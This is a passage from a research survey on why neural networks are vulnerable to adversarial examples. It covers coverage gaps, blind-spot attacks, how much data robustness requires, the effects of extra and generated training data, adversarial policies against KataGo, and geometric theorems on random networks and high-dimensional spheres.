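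Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested the same idea with far more data in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Their network had to decide whether a curve in a 60-by-60 image crosses itself. A program drew the curves and could compute the true label of each one, even after an attack had changed it. After training on 66 million images, a ResNet-34 had a test accuracy of 98.75%. Pixel changes with an L2 size of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks that could only redraw the curve never reduced it below 94.8% at any of the nine sizes they tried.

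The remaining errors were mostly hard cases. Of the images that the network misclassified without an attack, 53% were so close to the true boundary between the classes that a tiny change to the curve would alter the correct answer, compared with 6% of ordinary test images. On-manifold attacks also tended to succeed on images closer to the boundary than usual, whereas pixel attacks worked on easy and hard images alike.

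Kindermans and Staats then added random pixel noise to the training images, which gave the network examples just off the manifold. This removed most of the vulnerability to small pixel attacks. The result is better evidence for a coverage gap than measuring where adversarial inputs lie, because filling the gap removed most of the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that noise helped little on MNIST, but their attacks were as large as their noise. In the curve experiment, by contrast, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 has a typical L2 size of 4.8, about 32 times that of the attack.

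### Evidence from photographs

Results are less clear for photographs because nobody knows the manifold they lie on. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that earlier work on off-manifold examples had used synthetic data and small datasets. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues used generative networks to approximate the manifold of CIFAR-10 and found that on-manifold attacks were very effective. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

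| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Ordinary PGD | On-manifold PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Adversarial, with ordinary PGD | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Adversarial, with on-manifold PGD | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Adversarial, with both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Training against one attack gave little protection from the other, so the two exploit different weaknesses. The figures do not show which weakness is greater, because the sizes of the two attacks are measured in different units and the on-manifold attack can change the pixels a lot. The generated images may also lie off the true manifold wherever the generative network is inaccurate.

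Xiao and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the same L2 limit for both attacks. They restricted changes to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most, or to the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% in the first case and 22% in the second, compared with 5.27% when the attack could use all 3,072 directions. Attacks can therefore succeed without using the directions in which images vary least. But 500 directions are far more than the 10 to 20 dimensions later estimated for a class of CIFAR-10 images, so even the first attack could leave the manifold in many directions.

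On-manifold attacks often succeed on CIFAR-10 and rarely succeed on the curves, and both results may be correct. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and the curve network had 66 million, so the CIFAR-10 networks should have many more errors on the manifold for an attack to find.

### The blind-spot attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked at gaps in the training sample instead. They measured how far a test image x is from the training set by averaging the distances to its k nearest training images:

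D(x) = (1/k) Σ |h(x) − h(xᵢ)|

Here h(x) is the list of features a network computes from x, and k was usually 5. They then attacked adversarially trained networks, using only test images the networks had classified correctly.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on images further from the training set. For CIFAR-10, the trend held when distance was measured using up to 1,000 of the nearest training images, with features from either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training thus seems to protect mainly images close to the training set. But distance may not be the cause, because unusual images also tend to be ambiguous and close to a decision boundary.

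To create images that adversarial training had not covered, Zhang and colleagues changed the contrast and brightness of test images:

x′ = αx + β

where pixel values run from −0.5 to 0.5. They then looked for a small perturbation that would fool the network on x′. They call this a blind-spot attack, and x′ itself is still an ordinary-looking digit that the network classifies correctly.

The table shows the results for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against changes of up to 0.3. The researchers used that limit and a stricter one that they scaled down with the contrast. The columns for the brightest background show the highest value the attacker can give an originally black pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1. These values are calculated from α, β and the limit.

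| α | β | Accuracy on x′ | Brightest background, limit 0.3 | Attack success | Brightest background, limit 0.3α | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0.30 | 9.70% | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 0.35 | 75.20% | 0.32 | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 0.40 | 93.65% | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.40 | 94.85% | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.50 | 99.55% | 0.44 | 95.45% |
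| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 0.45 | 98.60% | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 0.60 | 99.95% | 0.51 | 99.95% |

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 rarely produced a background brighter than 0.30. Across all the settings, attack success rises steadily as the attacker gets further past that value. The calculated values suggest that the network learned to ignore grey up to the level present in training, and that the data did not determine how it should treat anything brighter.

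This is good evidence that a coverage gap can leave an adversarially trained network open to attack, but weaker evidence for the distance measure. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same D for reduced-contrast images as for the originals, so the measure failed to detect the blind spots they had created.

They also estimate that about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images already lie in blind spots, but they don't say how far from the training data an image must be to count. The estimate seems to come from the network's error rate under attack. In their test, the network classified 87.0% of images correctly, and the attack succeeded on 37.9% of those, or 33% of all test images. Adding the 13% that the network misclassified without an attack gives a total error rate of 46%. An estimate based on attack success cannot show that a lack of nearby training data caused that success.

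### How far a class extends through image space

Most of these studies look close to real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead measured how widely the images that a network confidently assigns to a class are spread through the whole space of possible images. For a class c, they study the region

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

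where p(c | x) is the network's confidence in class c and D is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the confidence, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

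where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th main direction. If the samples varied equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d_PR would be 10.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a manifold of dimension d,

P(r₂ / r₁ > m) = m^(−d)

so the two distances become more alike as d grows. The median ratio is about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The estimate comes out too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so for the networks' regions it is usually a lower bound.

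| Model and images | Pixel values | Participation ratio: model's region | Participation ratio: natural images | Two-neighbour estimate: model's region | Two-neighbour estimate: natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | about 150 | about 24 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
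| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region spread so widely comes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it.

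CLIP learned from captions instead of fixed classes, so the gap does not depend on one kind of training. For CLIP, the researchers defined the region as images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against simple captions, so the region would leave out most real pictures of cats. A caption of random letters gave a region of about the same dimension as a meaningful caption did. The spread therefore reflects how CLIP responds to images unlike any photograph more than what it has learned about bedrooms or cats.

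The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio, which measures how the samples are spread and so also depends on where they started. Strictly, the region itself has all 3,072 dimensions for every such network, including the robust ones, because a network's confidence changes continuously and any image inside the region is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also inside. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the participation ratio would be about D/(1 + D/N). The researchers used up to a million samples, which gives about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. These are almost exactly the values they found for ordinary networks, so the samples had apparently hardly moved from the noise they started as. The result still means that an ordinary network will confidently assign almost any noise image to any class after a small change, but it does not describe a surface comparable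 to the manifold of natural images.

### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as an ellipsoid of dimension d with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions outside the ellipsoid therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, a random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts.

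For D = 3,072 and d = 10, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as between two random images. For an ellipsoid of full dimension, the researchers report about 50. The formula gives only about 11 for the radii they used because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but an exact calculation agrees with their figure. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while the largest change within an L∞ limit of 8/255 has a length of 1.7. The model explains why wider regions are closer, but the changes it predicts are larger than those in typical adversarial examples.

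The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, and those regions were further from random noise. For the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional regions looked like horses, dogs or deer. For one of these networks, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the participation ratio for deer was 80. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

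These correlations do not establish that a widely spread region causes vulnerability. Adversarial training pushes wrong answers away from real images, and may shrink the regions elsewhere as a side effect. The two trends are also not independent tests, because both measurements come from the same searches. If a search ends close to its starting noise, the distance will be small and the samples will be spread almost as widely as the noise. The distances are upper limits, since a better search might find a closer point. The search failed altogether for two combinations of network and class.

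Robust accuracy and participation ratio can be only loosely connected. One network in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, although the participation ratios of its regions ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently resist many attacks on photographs and still classify almost any noise as a frog. The researchers did find that, across networks, distances measured from natural images closely track those measured from noise, so the noise results are relevant to photographs, but they measure behavior on photographs only indirectly.

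### Why location does not explain shared errors

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that a gap between the number of input values and the dimension of the data can by itself make a model vulnerable. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the gap does not affect accuracy on new data, but it makes the network easier to fool with changes that move inputs off the data manifold.

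Such a weakness need not be shared across models. Suppose a border pixel is black (value 0) in every training image. In a fully connected network, the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, so the weights attached to that pixel get no gradient. They keep their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. An attacker who brightens the pixel exploits those values, which differ between training runs, so the weakness would be specific to each run even though every network has the same gap in its training data.

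Models can make the same errors off the manifold only if something they learned on it also affects their predictions there. This could be a fragile pattern, like the faint texture in the earlier example of cat photographs. A picture of a dog with that texture has very low density because the source hardly ever combines the two, but models trained on separate samples could all classify it as a cat. The picture would lie in a coverage gap, and the pattern would explain why the models agree.

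A direct test would take adversarial examples made against one network with perturbations of equal size, and separate those that also fool networks trained on other samples from those that don't. If the examples that transfer lie no further from the data than the rest, something other than location must determine which weaknesses the networks share.

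## Whether more training data removes the vulnerability

A larger training sample contains fewer misleading chance patterns, so if overfitting causes adversarial examples, more data should make a model harder to fool. But a larger sample also includes more rare inputs, which shrinks gaps in coverage, and either change could explain an improvement. If a model stays just as vulnerable while its training sample grows, neither chance patterns nor gaps in coverage can explain much of the problem.

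The effect of more data also depends on the training method. In adversarial training, the model also trains on slightly altered copies of each extra photograph, which the source of the photographs would almost never produce.

### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated the sample sizes for a simple data source with two equally common classes. Each input has d values:

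x = yθ + σg

The label y is 1 or −1, θ is a fixed vector of length √d, and g is standard normal noise. The noise level σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). As in the earlier worked example, the learner's weights w are the average of its n examples, with those from the second class multiplied by −1.

This learner needs only one example to reach 99% accuracy, whatever the number of input values, d. To reach 99% robust accuracy against L∞ changes of up to ε, it needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to ε²√d, except when ε is very small.

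The difference comes from how errors in the weights add up. Each weight has an error of about σ/√n. On a new input, these errors are multiplied by unrelated noise and mostly cancel, leaving an average score of about d. An attacker can shift the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, where the absolute values keep the errors from cancelling. When the errors are large, this shift is about 0.8εdσ/√n. The learner resists the attack only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ², and σ² can be as large as a constant times √d.

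To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose d is 150,528 (the number of values in a standard ImageNet input), every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 13 and ε is 0.25.

| Training examples | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 8% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

More data solves the problem here because a robust classifier exists and the learner only has to find it. In the earlier example with two class centres, even unlimited data left the boundary close to typical inputs because the signal was much weaker. Each value shifted by only 0.036 between the midpoint and a class centre. Here it shifts by 1, which is four times the most an attacker can change it.

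### Why no learning method avoids the requirement

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that other learners cannot do much better than averaging. They draw every entry of θ from a standard normal distribution, so a learner can know about θ only what the sample reveals. The best estimate of θ from n examples is then

z = (n / (n + σ²)) · (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

As far as the learner can tell, new inputs from one class form a cloud centred on z, and those from the other class form an identical cloud centred on −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract z from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. Both clouds then have the same centre, so any rule the learner has chosen will be right half the time on average. The robust error of every learner is therefore at least

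½ · P(√(n / (σ² + n)) · max|vᵢ| ≤ ε)

where v is a list of d standard normal values. This gives a minimum sample size proportional to ε²√d / log d, close to what averaging needs.

The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. With the σ and d of the invented example and a single training example, the bound applies only when ε is above about 0.35, so at an ε of 0.25 it does not rule out a learner that does better than averaging.

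The attacker in this proof computes z from the training sample without using the classifier, so one perturbation works against every classifier trained on that sample. Schmidt and colleagues compare this with the transfer seen between neural networks. But the perturbation would not transfer well between disjoint samples. In the invented example with ten training examples, an attack on one classifier lowers its average score by 84%, but lowers the score of a classifier trained on ten other examples by only 5%. Every learning method is vulnerable in this model, but the perturbation that works depends on the training sample. This kind of data shortage therefore cannot explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

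### A data source that needs only one example

The requirement also depends on the data source. In a second model, each input value is either 1 or −1, and the probability that it agrees with its class pattern exceeds one half by a margin of about d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers can withstand an ε of at most three times the margin, and robustness at that limit again takes them roughly √d times as many examples.

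A small change to the classifier removes the need for more data. If the classifier first rounds every value to 1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough for 99% robust accuracy. The source never produces a value between −1 and 1, so the altered inputs all lie in a coverage gap that no amount of data would fill. The rounding step is designed to handle these inputs correctly.

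Schmidt and colleagues gave MNIST networks a fixed first layer that thresholds the pixels. These networks needed far fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, such a layer made no significant difference.

### Failure on new images and failure on training images

Schmidt and colleagues measured the effect of sample size on real images by training networks on growing subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At each size they kept the best result from networks trained with different values of ε. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

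They also found that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. That gap of about 50 points is overfitting in the strict sense, and it is larger than robust overfitting, the drop in accuracy on attacked test images late in training.

Ordinary networks do not have this gap between robustness on training images and robustness on new ones, because attacks succeed even on their training images, as they did in the first experiment in 2013. More data should therefore help adversarial training much more than ordinary training, and the experiments support this.

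### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 photographs to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn. A classifier picked the 50,000 that best matched each class, and the researchers excluded any close to a test image. They then trained in three steps:

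1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the new photographs.
3. Train a new network on everything, with a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output within ε.

They also trained a network on the same enlarged set without the adversarial step. The attacks had an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
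|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, original images | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial, with 500,000 more | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary, with 500,000 more | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row is the clearest test of the overfitting explanation for ordinary networks. Eleven times as much data raised clean accuracy slightly and produced no robustness at this ε. The extra data might still have increased the smallest change needed to fool the network, but a test at a single large ε would not show that.

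Extra photographs still improve adversarial training when the attacks are stronger. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lists 59.53% accuracy under these attacks for the network trained with extra photographs and 53.08% for the earlier one trained without them. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks whose accuracy they could guarantee against every attack within a limit. At a limit of 2/255, the extra photographs raised the guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%, so weak attacks cannot explain the benefit.

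Correct labels for the new images hardly mattered. On SVHN, with an ε of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 75.3% with 73,000 labelled images to 86.0% when 531,000 unlabelled images were added, and to 86.4% when those added images had their true labels. Their theory for the two-cloud data source is consistent with this. A learner needs only enough labels to train a roughly accurate first classifier, which can then label the remaining inputs, because wrong labels weaken the average without changing its direction.

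Two popular ways of masking or transforming existing training images improved clean accuracy but gave essentially no extra robustness. New photographs did improve robustness, but with quickly diminishing returns, as the first 100,000 gave about half the gain of all 500,000. These results show that new inputs help adversarial training, but not whether they help by diluting accidental patterns in the training set or by covering more of the distribution the images come from.

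### Images from generative models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can supply far more training images than any photo collection. The table compares four networks listed in RobustBench that share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Additional photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
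| 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods differ too, so the images may not account for the whole improvement. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) makes a closer comparison on ImageNet, with an ε of 4/255. Adding 4 million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% and another's from 51.62% to 54.88%. The paper's CIFAR-10 figures suggest that longer training is not the main cause. With 1 million generated images, doubling the training time raised robust accuracy only from 63.35% to 63.96%. With 20 million images and three times that doubled training time, the same architecture reached 67.31%.

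Generated images are more useful than photographs for telling the two explanations apart. The generator behind these CIFAR-10 results was trained only on the original 50,000 images, so its output cannot add new facts about the source, such as what a rare kind of truck looks like. The large gain therefore suggests that much of the shortfall in adversarial training comes from memorizing individual images, which is overfitting. The evidence is not conclusive, because the generator may also accurately fill gaps between the original images.

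Huang and colleagues found another way to use the generator that requires no additional images. They trained the classifier to make its internal features resemble those of the diffusion model. Without generated images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 1 million generated images, the gain was smaller, from 63.35% to 64.09%, possibly because the two methods partly supply the same information.

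### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated what adversarial training could achieve with much more data and computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Nearly every image appeared only once in training, so repetition could not lead the networks to memorize it. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

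L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. More data can remove only the B term.

The fit predicts that a large loss will remain. For images as good as real ones, it predicts a loss of 0.53 after 10^25 arithmetic operations, with a floor, E, of 0.48. For images from one of the best generators available, the predicted loss is 0.61 and the floor is 0.56. Better images therefore lower the floor, which more images of the same quality cannot do.

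The researchers predict that accuracy on CIFAR-10 will plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The prediction extends far beyond the evidence, since their largest training run used a little over 10^21 operations. It also covers only one family of networks and one way of training them.

That run used 500 million training samples and produced a network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Another network reached 71.7%. It was trained only on generated images, so it could not have memorized any original CIFAR-10 photographs directly, though its generator might have.

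Some of the remaining errors are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the attack changed what a person sees. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Assuming they would get all the others right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. With help from GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau is suggestive, but the human figure comes from only three people and attacks on a single network.

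The 73.71% result leads the CIFAR-10 table in a version of RobustBench with entries up to late 2024. The best ImageNet entry reaches 59.68% robust accuracy at the smaller ε of 4/255. Ordinary networks score 0.00% in both tables. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network, from 2026, reached 72.03% with 50 million generated images. Extra data, larger networks and better methods have together improved adversarial training by more than 15 points, but it still fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images.

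### More data without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. For each model they measured how often an altered image caused an error on a photograph it had classified correctly. The rate fell slowly with n, the number of training images:

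success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(n)

This gives about 36% for the smallest training sets and 23% for the largest. Even that modest decline may overstate the effect of data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a tenfold increase in data.

The selection of images seemed to matter as well. A version of DINOv2, trained on a carefully chosen collection, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better.

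Unlike the attacks in most of this research, these included blur, geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic renderings, had no limit on ε, and did not use the model's gradients. The study measures resistance to visible disturbances not tailored to the particular model. It cannot show that ordinary training on billions of images protects against small adversarial changes. Salvatore and colleagues point out that CLIP, which was trained on a massive dataset, is still easy to fool.

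The computer-drawn curves used by Kindermans and Staats are a better test of small changes. A network trained on 66 million of them was still easy to fool until the researchers added random noise to its training images. More curves from the same program would never have supplied the different kind of input the network needed.

### A Go program that makes its own data

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. It learns from games against itself, so only computing power limits how much training data it can produce. Before each move it searches ahead, and the number of moves it evaluates, called visits, affects its strength.

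In *Adversarial policies in Go*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program. Their attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to protect. The attacker won all 1,000 games against a KataGo network that the researchers had already patched against a simpler attack.

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author reported that the network handles similar life-and-death problems well when no large ring is present. In many of the positions it misjudges, editing the stones to break the ring corrects the judgement, even when the other tactical features stay the same. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about defending KataGo, explained that such rings are rare in self-play, a gap in coverage that leaves the network with too few examples to learn them well. More self-play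 would add millions of games but very few rings, because neither side has learned to aim for one.

Other Go programs share the gap. The same kind of attack works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, although the researchers trained the original attacker only against KataGo. Accidents in KataGo's own games therefore cannot explain the shared weakness. All these programs use convolutional networks, so the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead, and the attack worked on it too. A coverage gap alone would not make the programs fail in the same way. They may all apply a rule that works for ordinary groups of stones but gives the wrong answer for rings, though the attacks do not identify such a rule.

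KataGo's developers then added adversarial positions to its training. After several months, a network from May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without searching ahead. That is good evidence that missing examples had caused the weakness, because supplying them largely repaired it. But further training produced attackers that could beat later versions. *Iterated adversarial training* describes what happened when the researchers alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

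| KataGo network | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | about 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| After repeated rounds of defence | Retrained, passes in its first moves | 512 | 91.5% |
| After repeated rounds of defence | Retrained, passes in its first moves | 4,096 | 5% |

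The figures for the December 2023 network come from *Adversarial policies in Go*. More search helps a lot, but even 65,536 visits did not make that network safe. Changing the setting for when KataGo may pass defeats the attacker in the last two rows, but another attacker also beat the same defence by threatening to split the links that hold a ring together.

An attacker in Go plays a whole game of legal moves rather than making a small change to a fixed input, so Go attacks are weak evidence about how many adversarial images come from coverage gaps. They do show how hard such a gap can be to close. The researchers found that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, but new attacks kept succeeding. Each repair added examples of the rings one attacker had built, and the next attacker built rings those examples did not cover.

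## Vulnerability without overfitting or missing data

A small change to almost any input can reverse the output of a neural network with random weights. Such a network has not been trained, so neither overfitting nor gaps in a dataset can explain this vulnerability. Similar results exist for trained networks whose data source has no gaps, and for networks that training makes vulnerable even though a robust solution exists. Some of these results explain why separately trained models fail in the same way, while others explain only why each model fails.

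### Networks with random weights

Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, extending earlier proofs for fully connected networks. The input x has n positions with d values each, where d is even, and the sign of the network's output is its answer. The first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The activation functions are odd, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. For any fixed input and any number τ, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32) that some perturbation no longer than

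τ · S / √(d − 2)

changes the answer, unless the output was exactly zero. S is the spectral norm of the d-by-n table of input values. It equals the input's length |x| when all the positions hold proportional values, and is smaller when they differ. The later layers can have any width and depth.

When n = 1, the theorem covers fully connected networks, and S equals |x|. A 95% probability requires a τ of about 10.9. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, the perturbation is then at most 2.8% of the input's length.

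The theorem is of little use for an ordinary first layer that slides over pixels, because each pixel has only three values. It is more useful if the first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with 768 values each. The limit is then 39% of the input's length if all the patches are alike and 2.8% if they are as different as possible. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are often alike, so the limit may be closer to 39%.

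The proof uses every rotated copy of the input, with the same rotation applied at each position. Because the first layer has no preferred direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a new random network. Reversing the input's sign is one of these rotations when d is even, so exactly half the copies get a positive answer. In high dimensions, any set containing half the copies comes very close to nearly all the others. Almost every copy is therefore near one with the opposite answer, and the original input is a typical copy. A second theorem gives a similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth. Neither theorem provides a way to find the perturbation, though earlier work on fully connected networks had shown that a single gradient step is enough.

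These theorems do not predict transfer and cannot explain errors shared by separately trained models, because a second network with its own random weights would be sensitive in an unrelated direction. In the simplest case, a random linear classifier, a perturbation chosen without knowing the weights reverses the answer less than 1% of the time when its length is 2.8% of the input's.

An untrained network also has no meaningful accuracy for an attack to reduce. Frei and colleagues object that these theorems about random networks do not explain adversarial examples in trained networks, which are not random.

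### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied networks trained on a data source with no gaps. The networks had to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on. The spheres shared a centre and had radii of 1 and 1.3. The researchers could generate as many points as they wanted, spread evenly over both spheres.

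A ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with each point used once. It made no errors on 20 million new points. An attack then searched for errors by moving points along the inner sphere, which never changes the correct answer. The average distance to an error was 0.18, whereas two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

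The researchers proved that any model with even a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. If the model gets a share q of the sphere wrong, the average distance to an error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − q) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are as far away as possible when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, and even a cap with a tiny share of the area reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 for one error in ten million. The researchers compared 60 networks of three designs with this limit. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the largest possible.

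The amount of training data affected whether one of these designs, a network that squares its internal values, had adversarial examples. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients fall within a certain range. Training on new points throughout produced a perfect network with no adversarial examples. Training on a fixed set of one million points left well over half the coefficients outside the range, although the network made no errors on 20 million random points. On a typical point, the coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the point along the axes where the coefficients are wrong.

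The theorem limits how far away errors can be but doesn't specify their direction. Two networks trained on separate samples could have errors near every point but in different places. The spheres are symmetric in every direction, so the data don't favor errors in any particular direction. High-dimensional geometry can therefore make each model vulnerable without producing a shared blind spot.

Real networks are more vulnerable than their error rates require. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of images but is on average 6.59 away from an image. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Robustness is possible even for data on two concentric spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest sample.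 Two points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart, so the method can use distances to identify points on the same sphere.

### When classes fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related theorem that applies even to a classifier that makes no errors. Images have n values between 0 and 1, so they lie in a cube with n dimensions. Suppose the density of one class is nowhere more than U times that of an even spread over the cube, and the classifier assigns this class to at most half the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance of ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

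1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The original theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected the exponent based on the proof in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

The argument resembles the one for spheres. The other labels cover at least half the cube, and all but a tiny part of the cube lies within ε of the region they cover. Unless the class is concentrated in that tiny part, most of its images are close to points with another label. If the class is spread evenly (U = 1), a perturbation of length 1 is enough to change the label of 99.3% of its images, however many pixels they have. For a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 4.6/255 gives a perturbation of about that length. The bound is much weaker for L∞ attacks.

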